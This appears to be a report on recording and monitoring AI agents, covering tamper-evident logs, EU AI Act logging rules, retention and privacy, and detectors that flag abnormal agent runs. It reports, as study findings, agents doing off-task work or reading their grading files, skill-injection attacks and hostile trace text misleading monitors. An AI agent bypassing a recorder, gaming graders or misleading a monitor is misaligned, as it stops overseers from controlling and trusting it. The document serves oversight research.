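Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with anchoring in a working prototype and measure the overhead this protection adds. Their software intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, the checks and approvals, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the chain of thought because, they argue, reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to keep reasoning traces, so a company can't fully follow both this design and the Consensus.

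After every hundred events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, covers all hundred. To prove that one event belongs to the batch, the company has to reveal only about seven other hashes instead of the 99 other events. The recorder then hashes the new root, Mₜ, together with the previous batch's chained value, Rₜ₋₁, to get Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). If someone deletes a whole batch, the next recorded chained value no longer matches the one computed from the remaining batches.

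Finally, the recorder publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. The published value is 32 bytes long and contains no customer information. The company keeps the events themselves in encrypted form.

To test the design, the researchers generated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the tampering. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no entry follows it. The Merkle tree exposed those too. Only the published roots could expose a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent histories and shows each to a different auditor.

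The nine-in-ten result probably overstates how well the chain detects edits, because the chain can expose an edit only if the person making it leaves the later hashes alone. Someone who recomputed them would have gone undetected at all ten positions. The full system's perfect score also depends on a copy of the log stored elsewhere. Without one, an auditor couldn't tell if an attacker had taken over the machine and cut off the end of the log.

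The measured overhead is small. With all features on, the recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to sign an anchor. These figures come mostly from artificial workloads, and the real traces in the study contained only 38 events.

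At a dozen records per refund run, the company would log 120,000 events a day and publish 1,200 anchors, about one every 72 seconds. At the prices the researchers assumed, this would cost about $2.75 a day on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and more than $8,000 a day on Ethereum itself.

Bindschaedler and colleagues are open about the threats that remain:

- The recorder never sees an action that bypasses it, and the log alone won't reveal the gap.
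- Once an attacker controls the machine, any new entry may be false.
- If the company loses the stored events, the anchor proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents.
- The operator can delay publishing anchors, or the blockchain may be unavailable, and either one lengthens the period in which changes go unnoticed.
- The recorder captures tool calls but not what happens inside the model or in messages that agents exchange by other routes.

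For the bypass problem, they suggest running the recording gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. They haven't built this, and it would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible.

Many companies wouldn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may suit two parties who agree on one in advance. Public anchoring is most useful when organisations have a dispute and haven't already chosen a neutral party. The researchers didn't test their system against these alternatives. A customer who disputes a 60-dollar refund can already use the payment provider's ledger, so anchoring the harness log on a blockchain would add little for her.

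### Records for the operator and evidence for outsiders

In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) separates records that serve the operator from evidence an outsider can check. KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is open-source software for governing agents. Quadri argues that the usual monitoring platforms produce "operator-internal audit", such as logs of who changed a setting, ran a test or signed in. Evidence for an outsider would have to identify the agent and let a third party verify the record cryptographically.

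KYA gives each run its own hash chain and stores the full prompts, responses, tool calls and approval decisions. Computing the hashes requires a secret key, so a database administrator who changes an entry can't repair the chain without it. But checking the chain requires the same key, so any auditor who can check entries can also forge them. Signatures avoid this problem because an auditor can check them with a public key, which can't be used to create them.

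Quadri overstates this protection in places. Quadri claims in one passage that not even the operator can rewrite the record, but the design assumes a trusted operator who holds the key. That operator could change an entry and recompute the chain. Quadri concedes elsewhere that anyone with the key can verify the chain and that verification by several parties is future work. By Quadri's own distinction, the current version improves the operator's records but doesn't yet give outsiders independent evidence.

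Separate chains for each run let many runs write to the log at once and let the company delete an expired run without disturbing the others. But the company could also delete an entire embarrassing run without breaking any other chain. It would need a separate, anchored list of runs to make that deletion visible.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. A provider develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

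Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't list tool calls or approvals, or require hash chains or a second writer. A company could therefore keep the required logs and still be unable to prove that a clerk approved a payment. Technical standards may add some of this detail, and Zhao reports that a European standard on logging was awaiting approval in late September 2026.

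Two other articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cover keeping the logs. Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Because both duties cover only logs under the company's control, a company that uses an agent may have very little to keep if a vendor hosts the agent and stores the harness log on the vendor's servers.

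Software that promises compliance can get retention periods wrong. Quadri gives the AI Act's retention period as seven years in one place and ten in another, and neither figure is the Act's minimum for logs. The ten years may come from Article 18, which covers technical documentation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such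 a change.

Whether a general-purpose agent has to meet these duties depends on what it is for. Working alone or calling tools doesn't make a system high-risk under the Act. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The refund agent almost certainly falls outside the duties, since refunding customers for broken lamps is neither an Annex III use nor part of a regulated product. A general office assistant would usually fall outside them too.

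A company can make an AI system high-risk without changing the software. If the company uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, for example, it can become the provider under Article 25. The company would then need logs that the assistant's harness may not have been built to produce. A company that expects to put an agent to new uses therefore has good reason to log more than the law currently requires.

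### Long retention and privacy

Storing the log is cheap even over long periods. At Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, ten years of the refund agent's log would take up about 224 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Full copies of letters and order records would take more space, but the larger problem is that they contain names, addresses, complaints and card details. A thief who obtained the trail would learn far more about the customers than anyone needs to know to apply the refund policy.

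Traces are still worth keeping for a long time, because harm may come to light months after the run that caused it, and an auditor may need old runs to find out when a change in behaviour began. But EU data-protection law allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and the six-month minimum doesn't settle how much longer is acceptable. In one of Quadri's examples, a bank has to keep part of a loan application's chain for 25 years because a single entry carries a security label, although it could delete the ordinary personal data after six years.

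A log can ease this conflict by keeping only hashes in the chain and storing the contents elsewhere, as Sharif's format does. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents, keeps their hashes and adds an entry recording the deletion, so the chain still passes verification. An auditor can confirm that the agent requested a payment and that the system allowed it, but can no longer see whose card received the money.

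Deleting a key instead of the contents only works if the company can't recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, which it derives from a key for the whole batch, so destroying the event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy or replace the batch key, which means one customer's request could affect a hundred events, many of them about other people. The batch keys are derived from a master secret in the same way, so the company would also have to make sure that this secret couldn't recreate the deleted batch key.

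Even then, the record may not be anonymous. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether such deletion satisfies the EU's data-protection law, partly because the remaining details could still identify a person. A time and an order number might be enough to do so. A plain hash can also reveal short, predictable contents. Someone who suspects that a certain customer received 60 dollars can hash that guess and compare the result with the stored hash. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the contents before hashing them, then deleting that value along with the contents.

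### Who can read the log

Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to hand over the logs they control when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. The Omnibus also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. Neither provision lets a customer or an independent researcher inspect an agent's log. For an agent outside the high-risk class, access depends mostly on contracts, courts and the operator's goodwill.

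If only the operator can read the log, nobody else can use it to contradict the operator. The refund company could announce that its agent made no bad payments in March, and outsiders could not check the claim. The company could also release 50 genuine, favorable runs and withhold the embarrassing ones, and each released run would still pass its integrity check. Any argument for giving the agent more freedom because of its record would then depend on the honesty of the company that benefits from that freedom.

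An auditor can examine a few runs without seeing every customer's data. With Agent Flight Recorder, a company can release the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that those events belong to the anchored log. She should pick the three herself, from a complete index that shows each event's time and tool but not its contents. If the company picks them, she proves only that its chosen examples are real. The company can still withhold the keys, and a court that obtained a batch key could open every event in the batch.

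If a company gives its auditor a huge plain-text log, the auditor may still be unable to find what matters in it. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search on structured fields returned only that match. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries, and they compared their system with a plain log rather than a mature audit product, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice.

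Zhao advises companies that buy agents to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, because after a disputed payment the vendor may be the only party with the record and may have the most to lose by releasing it.

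## How abnormal behaviour is defined and detected

Even with a complete and accurate log of 10,000 refund runs, the company needs a monitor to pick out which run to open. The monitor's designers first have to decide whether it should look for behaviour that is unusual, breaks a rule or does damage. These categories overlap less than one might expect, so a monitor designed for one can miss the others completely.

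### Abnormal, forbidden and harmful

A run is abnormal if it departs from the baseline, forbidden if it breaks a rule, and harmful if it leaves somebody worse off than they should be. A monitor can find abnormal runs by comparing them with other runs, and forbidden ones by comparing them with the rules. Harm depends on what happens in the world, which the log records only in part.

| Refund run | Abnormal | Forbidden | Harmful |
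|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 900 dollars to a new account without opening an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manufacturer recalls a kettle, and the agent pays its first recall refunds | Yes | No | No |
| The agent skips a required check, as it often does, and pays a valid claim | No | Yes | No |
| The agent sends one customer's address to another, which no rule mentions | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer lies about a broken lamp, and the agent pays her 60 dollars | No | No | Yes |
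| The agent has always refunded the full price of mugs bought on sale | No | No | Yes |

The kettle recall gives the agent a new but harmless task. Several hundred customers ask for refunds on the same product in one afternoon, and many of the kettles are years old. A monitor that compares the agent's runs with last month's will flag these refunds, although the agent is doing exactly what the company wants. The alerts will continue until someone adds recall refunds to the baseline. Agents will often trigger false alarms like these, because companies use them partly to handle requests that nobody planned for.

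Some systems block any abnormal behaviour. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that compares an agent's tool calls with known legitimate executions and blocks any action that falls outside them. If those executions didn't include a product recall, the first customer with a recalled kettle would have to wait for a person. That may be acceptable for an agent with one narrow job, but the system will block more legitimate work as the job gets wider.

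### Faults that are part of the baseline

Suppose a mug normally costs 25 dollars, the company sold it for 15 during a sale, and the agent has refunded 25 for these sale purchases since its first day. The policy says only to refund "the price of the item", so the agent breaks no rule, but the company loses ten dollars each time. Every such refund in the baseline contains the same mistake, so a monitor that learns from the baseline will treat it as normal. Engineers call a baseline like this contaminated. Once staff correct the agent, the monitor may even flag the correct refunds of 15 dollars as faults because they depart from the baseline.

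A few bad runs in the baseline can also make a monitor less sensitive. Suppose honest payments average 60 dollars, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 20 dollars. A monitor that flags payments more than four standard deviations above the average then has a threshold of 140 dollars. If 1% of the baseline payments were frauds of 900 dollars each, the average would rise to about 68 dollars, the standard deviation to about 86 and the threshold to about 412. The monitor would then not flag a fraudulent payment of 400 dollars.

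The company can't find such faults by making more comparisons with the same baseline. It needs an outside reference, such as the record of what customers originally paid, or people who read a random sample of runs before adding them to the baseline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, had a language model check the reasoning in 37,625 published traces that were meant to demonstrate expert behaviour, and discarded about one in twelve. A month of ordinary refund runs probably needs at least as much checking.

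### From computer users to AI agents

People used abnormal behaviour as a warning sign long before AI agents existed. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Dorothy Denning (1987) proposed searching a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use, on the hypothesis that an intruder would use the system differently from its legitimate users. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal activity, such as how often they log in or how much processor time their programs take. It compares new audit records with the profile and reports departures. Denning left open whether the model could distinguish intrusions from other causes of unusual behaviour.

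By 2010, two decades of research had produced few anomaly detectors that people used on real networks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity, so it can detect that an event is unfamiliar but not whether it is malicious. Network traffic varies so much that unfamiliar but harmless events are common, and an analyst has to investigate each one.

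The objection applies to agents too, since their behaviour varies with every task. But an agent's trace, unlike network traffic, usually includes a statement of what the agent is supposed to be doing. A monitor can therefore check whether a payment fits the customer's request as well as whether it is unusual. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between detectors that use explicit signals from the agent's behaviour and those that use language models to interpret the trace in light of the task and its safety requirements.

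### Counts and thresholds

The simplest monitors work with numbers, such as the size of a payment, the length of a run or the refunds paid in an hour. In one of Denning's methods, the monitor calculates the average m and standard deviation s of a quantity in the baseline, then flags a new value x if |x − m| > d × s, where the designer chooses d. If the refund agent usually pays about 400 refunds an hour and suddenly pays 1,200, the monitor raises an alert. It would raise the same alert whether a fault made the agent pay everyone three times or the kettle recall led to more genuine claims.

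The choice of d limits false alarms only loosely. However the values are distributed, at most 1/d² of them can lie more than d standard deviations from the average. With d = 4, that is 6.25%, or up to 625 of the agent's 10,000 daily runs. If the values followed a bell curve, the monitor would flag fewer than one run a day. Refunds don't follow a bell curve, because a shop sells many mugs and a few sofas, so the company would have to count the alerts to learn the actual number. Neither figure holds once customers' behaviour changes.

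A monitor can also compare several counts at once. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, count the commands an agent runs, the files it uses and the servers it contacts, then convert each count into a share of its type. To compare two runs, they add up the smaller of the two shares for every item and divide by the sum of the larger ones:

similarity = Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

Here p and q are an item's shares in the two runs. Suppose a normal refund run makes four different tool calls once each, so each has a share of 0.25. Another run opens the order record seven times and makes the other three calls once each. Its shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the similarity is 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38. The low score would lead a reviewer to the repeated lookups. But a run that makes every call twice, including the payment, gets a similarity of 1 because the shares stay the same.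 The company would need to count payments separately.

To test the measure, Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. This was an easy test, because they paired each task with the one whose written guidance differed most from its own.

The reports were more useful when people read them. Two researchers inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six it had read the files used to grade its work. The researchers saw the full lists of commands, files and servers along with the scores, so we don't know how many of these cases the scores alone would have revealed.

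Detectors that learn from such counts have had very uneven results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one that used 16 measurements per trace and detected up to 98% of failures, and another, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, the refund company would get more than 6,600 false alarms a day, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate.

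### Explicit rules

A rule-based monitor needs no baseline because it checks recorded events against written conditions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules by how much of the trace they need. A limit of 200 dollars per payment needs only the payment request. A rule that the agent may pay only a card listed on the order also needs an earlier event, the opening of the order. A rule that a clerk's approval expires after ten minutes also needs the time between events. Rules of this kind cannot check the meaning of free text, such as whether a customer's letter describes a broken lamp.

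When an agent runs scripts, the events in the harness log may be too coarse for useful rules. Bühler and colleagues apply their rules to system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Their software records these calls for the agent and every program it starts.

AgentSpy separates prohibitions from obligations. "Never pay more than 200 dollars" is a prohibition, and a single payment request is enough to show that the agent has broken it. "Tell the customer about the refund" is an obligation, and the monitor can't detect a failure to meet it until the run ends. AgentSpy therefore raises alerts for broken prohibitions but reports only a score for obligations. Its prohibitions cover reading secret credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and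 contacting unlisted servers.

The researchers tested these rules on attacks from a benchmark called Skill-Inject. The attacks came in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In 25 runs the skill told the agent to run a malicious script, and in another 25 the researchers removed that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. The rules flagged 14 of those (78%) and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs.

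Both figures are less precise than they look. The researchers repeated each of five attacks five times, and the rules detected four of the attacks whenever the agent carried them out and missed the fifth every time. Having no false alarms in 32 runs is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 9%. The researchers didn't run a competing detector on the same attacks, so the test can't show whether these rules are better than the alternatives.

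The missed attack changed a setting inside the agent's own workspace, where the agent had permission to write, and would have caused harm only through a later action. A new rule could flag that change, but, as with any fixed list, someone has to think of it first. A rule written for a particular fault can at least detect it even if the fault has been present since the first day.

Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between runs with and without the monitoring software in twelve comparisons, each with ten runs of each kind. With so few runs, they could have detected only a large slowdown, but any smaller one would be minor compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

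### Models trained on sequences of steps

The sequence of an agent's actions can reveal a fault that counting them would miss. The refund agent normally opens the order, checks for earlier refunds, pays and then writes to the customer. If it pays first and opens the order afterwards, the counts are the same, but the check comes too late to prevent a duplicate refund. A company could write a rule for this case, while a model trained on past traces can learn the usual sequence without one.

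Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 good traces. It works in four steps:

1. An existing language tool converts the task and each step of the trace into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. One part of the network compresses the task into 128 numbers, and another compresses the whole sequence of steps into 128 numbers.
3. Training moves each task's numbers closer to those of its own trace and further from those of other tasks' traces. A large distance later suggests that the agent is following the wrong plan.
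4. A third part of the network tries to rebuild the steps from the compressed sequence. A poor reconstruction suggests that the order or the steps are unfamiliar.

Training minimises L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild, where the two terms measure the errors in steps 3 and 4. Advani reports accuracy mainly as an F1 score, which combines precision P and the true-positive rate R as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The score was 0.82 with matching alone, 0.75 with rebuilding alone and 0.92 with both.

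The anomalies in the main test were synthetic. GPT-5 inserted one to three out-of-place steps into good traces. Most were probably errors rather than deliberate harm, although some were dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky location. In one published example, the agent closes a music app while looking for new songs, which is abnormal but hardly harmful.

Advani tested the network on traces from two sources. It detected 86% of the anomalies in one and 93% in the other, and the published precision figures imply false-positive rates of about 9% and 4%. Older anomaly detectors, which averaged all the steps in a trace, had F1 scores of at most 0.69, because one bad step has little effect on an average. Four language models scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on the combined set. The best was slightly more accurate than Advani's network but took 603 milliseconds per trace, compared with 32 for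 the network on a graphics processor.

The network's performance on real failures is harder to judge. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failures in systems with several agents. Neither set contained normal traces, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Two of the language models flagged all 184 failure logs, but this doesn't show that they can tell failures from normal behaviour. The network also did worse on longer traces, because it has to compress every trace into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Its F1 score was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with eleven or more.

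TrajAD avoids part of Sommer and Paxson's objection by training a model on examples of bad runs as well as good ones. Liu and colleagues took each good trace, inserted a fault at a chosen step and had a language model write a plausible continuation. This gave them 63,484 traces, half normal and half anomalous, from 13 kinds of task such as mathematics, programming and web navigation. The faults were of three types, described here with refund examples:

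- In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or makes a wrong tool call, such as looking up the wrong order.
- In an inefficient process, it reaches the right result with useless steps, such as opening the same order three times.
- In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on when it should stop, for example by paying a refund that it has already paid.

All of these errors were synthetic, and none was deliberate harm. Human reviewers of 500 of the traces agreed with the labels for error type 96.2% of the time and for error location 94.5% of the time.

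After training on this set, a model with four billion parameters detected 82.5% of anomalies, compared with 69.0% for the same model without this training and 69.6% for a model twice as large, also without it. The training helped far more with finding the faulty step. The trained model identified the step and described the fault correctly in 53.8% of cases, while no model without this training did so in more than 9.1%. Liu and colleagues required a description because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. Their main results include the trained model's precision, 82.9%, but not its false-positive rate or speed. They compared it only with models of eight billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether a much larger model would need special training.

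Liu and colleagues also tested the model on a domain left out of its training, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. The model detected anomalies there almost as well as one trained on that domain, but it located the faulty step in 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the other model. A company that trained such a model on other firms' agents might therefore get useful alerts about its own refund agent, but its staff would have to do more to find out what went wrong. The model might also miss faults unlike the three types its designers chose.

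### Language models that read the trace

A general language model can read the trace as a human reviewer would. It receives the task, the recorded steps and instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Suppose a refund policy covers only broken goods, and a customer writes that her lamp works well but clashes with her sofa. The agent records the lamp as broken and refunds 60 dollars. The amount is ordinary, the steps are in the right order, and the agent breaks no rule that a simple program could check. A language model that reads the customer's message can detect that it doesn't support the refund.

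A monitor that reads the agent's trace addresses Sommer and Paxson's objection most directly, because it can judge whether an unusual run makes sense. It could recognise the kettle refunds as legitimate if someone gave it the recall notice. But it can reach different verdicts on the same trace, and Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in the trace can mislead it. Its performance also depends on what it is allowed to read, such as the agent's chain of thought. Reading every action is expensive, so several designs, including Anthropic's two-pass classifier for Claude Code, use a cheaper check first.

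### Choosing which actions to examine

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses explicit rules to decide which actions a language model examines. A rule can match a single pending action, such as a certain kind of command, or a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then preparing to send something out. When a rule matches, the harness waits while the model reads the task and the recent trace and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system then blocks the action and stops the agent. At the refund company, the rules might let order lookups through without review and have the model examine any payment that follows a change of card.

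The researchers didn't write the rules by hand. They started with one rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. The same language model that did the auditing then studied the system's mistakes and proposed new rules and new auditing instructions. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ × C/C₀

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, C is the average number of tokens used per run, and C₀ is the average for the initial version. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, and providers usually charge by the token. The weight λ, set at 0.1, determines how much token use affects the score. The initial version detected 47.5% of harmful runs in the tuning set with a 5% false-positive rate, so it scored 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, it detected 95% with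 a 7.5% false-positive rate and used less than half as many tokens, which raised the score to 0.829.

This formula wouldn't suit every company, because it gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. For the refund company, an extra point of detection would catch one more harmful run every hundred days, while an extra point of false alarms would add about a hundred alerts every day. Costs aside, J would therefore be the right score only if missing a harmful run were about 10,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

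For the final test, the researchers replayed 149 runs (81 harmful, 68 safe) from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office work. Agents had produced the bad steps themselves during staged tasks, and nobody had inserted them afterwards. Some agents had followed malicious requests, and others had handled harmless ones carelessly. The researchers kept only runs on which an automatic check and a language model agreed, which probably made the test easier by removing unclear cases.

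| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Actions examined per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than a model that examined everything, but missed seven more harmful runs. It also halved the false-positive rate, though that difference came from only four safe runs. If refund runs used as many tokens as these, the gate would save about 332 million tokens a day. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens but didn't report how long the agent had to wait.

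Ten harmful runs were flagged only by the full audit. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, and the rules had nothing to match because the log identified the button by number and left out its text. In the other five runs, the auditor had seen the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

The true detection rate may be well below 72.8%, because the researchers counted blocked traces as detections. The auditor was a commercial model, and its provider's safety filter sometimes blocked traces with harmful content. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 depended on such a block, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Flagging a blocked trace is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the auditor interpreted the trace correctly.

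The false alarm rate also varied a lot. The tuned system flagged 24.2% of the 33 safe runs that the researchers had reserved for checking it, about four times the rate in the final test. A company would need to measure the rate on its own agent's work before relying on either figure.

Finally, the researchers staged attacks in two small systems of cooperating agents. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store. The gated monitor flagged all 20 attack runs before the harmful action and none of the 20 harmless runs, using over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The harmless runs contained few sensitive operations that might have raised a false alarm, and the gate selected almost nothing in them.

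### When the trace is too long

A language model that judges short traces well may fail on long ones. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, using a simulated assistant that reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends. They lengthened the traces to more than 50,000 tokens by adding irrelevant email and file searches, and made pairs of harmless and harmful runs that differed only in the violation. In the harmful runs, the assistant paid the wrong address or person, split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, or spent money from the wrong budget. These synthetic violations represented deliberate misconduct rather than ordinary errors.

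Seven Claude models acted as monitors and scored each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The researchers measured the suspicion gap, Δ, the average score of the harmful runs minus that of the harmless ones. If harmful runs average 4 and harmless ones 2, the gap is 2, and the company can set a useful threshold between them. If both average 3, the scores don't help. In traces longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher average scores than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in traces of more than 50,000 tokens.

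Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, in which a model that can't keep track of the facts in a long trace rates everything as suspicious. Their remedy uses two models. The first reads the full trace and writes a ledger of the relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive money and who did, without judging them. The second receives only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. With this method, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest traces.

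The ledger also reduced refusals. When the violation was a split payment, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any trace of up to 40,000 tokens and most of the longer ones, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering. Asking a model to extract facts from a log avoided these refusals, but the neutral wording also meant that the second model sometimes failed to recognise the listed payments as a violation. The weakest of the seven models gained little from the ledger on the harder types.

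The comparison probably overstates the benefit of splitting the work. The researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each type of violation, so the first model knew which facts mattered. They gave the standard monitor only a general request to look for concerning behaviour, and told it that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope with longer traces.

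A single refund run is short enough to avoid the problem, but some harm is visible only across many runs, for example when one customer collects small refunds under several names. A monitor that read a full day's traces together would have to process far more than 50,000 tokens. The company could instead extract one line per run, with the order, the amount, the card and any approval, and have a second model judge the list. This would work only if the extraction step kept the detail that connects those runs, such as a shared delivery address.

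## False alarms, human review and delay

A monitor that flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones would outperform most of the detectors described so far. At the refund company, more than 99% of the monitor's alerts would still be false, because so few of the agent's runs are harmful. Someone has to read those alerts, and a harmful run may have done its damage before the reviewer reaches it.

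### Why most alerts are false

Let π be the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, and let TPR and FPR be the true-positive and false-positive rates. The monitor correctly flags π × TPR of all runs and wrongly flags (1 − π) × FPR of them. Precision, the share of alerts that point to a harmful run, is therefore:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged run is harmful, which is the monitor's precision. The company's 10,000 daily runs include about one harmful run and 9,999 harmless ones. The monitor flags 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 harmful runs and 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 harmless ones a day, so its precision is 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low because only about 0.01% of runs are harmful, but an alert still raises the probability of harm about 90-fold.

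If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 17 hours of review a day, or two full-time clerks. They spend almost 19 hours on review for each harmful run they find. That much work would not be worth it to catch a mistaken 60-dollar refund, but it would be to catch a leak of the customer database. The table shows how the review burden changes with the false-positive rate if the monitor always flags 90% of harmful runs.

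| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% | 83 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% | 18 minutes |

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare an event is and expect most alerts about it to be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined this problem in computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered much less, since catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them would reduce the share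 of real alarms only from 66% to 58% at the lower false-positive rate. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, and he doubted that any detector could get it low enough.

The refund company has the same problem. Catching every harmful run would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. For an alert to have a 50% chance of being real, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless runs. The company would need about 33,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a monitor had reached that rate, so a test on a few dozen safe runs is far too small.

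By the same arithmetic, a pass from a monitor is less reassuring than it seems. A run picked at random already has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, and a pass from this monitor raises that only to 99.999%.

### Four ways to reduce the load

The company can rank its alerts and read only the top of the list. Suppose its staff have two hours a day, enough to read twelve alerts. If the monitor's scores can't separate real alerts from false ones, the staff will find a harmful run about every nine days. If the scores put a flagged harmful run among the top twelve half the time, they'll find about three a week. Reading only the top of the list lowers the share of harmful runs that people find, because nobody reads the other 89 alerts. If the company ranks alerts by the money at stake, a fault that loses ten dollars at a time, like the full-price refunds for sale mugs, would stay at the bottom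 of the list indefinitely.

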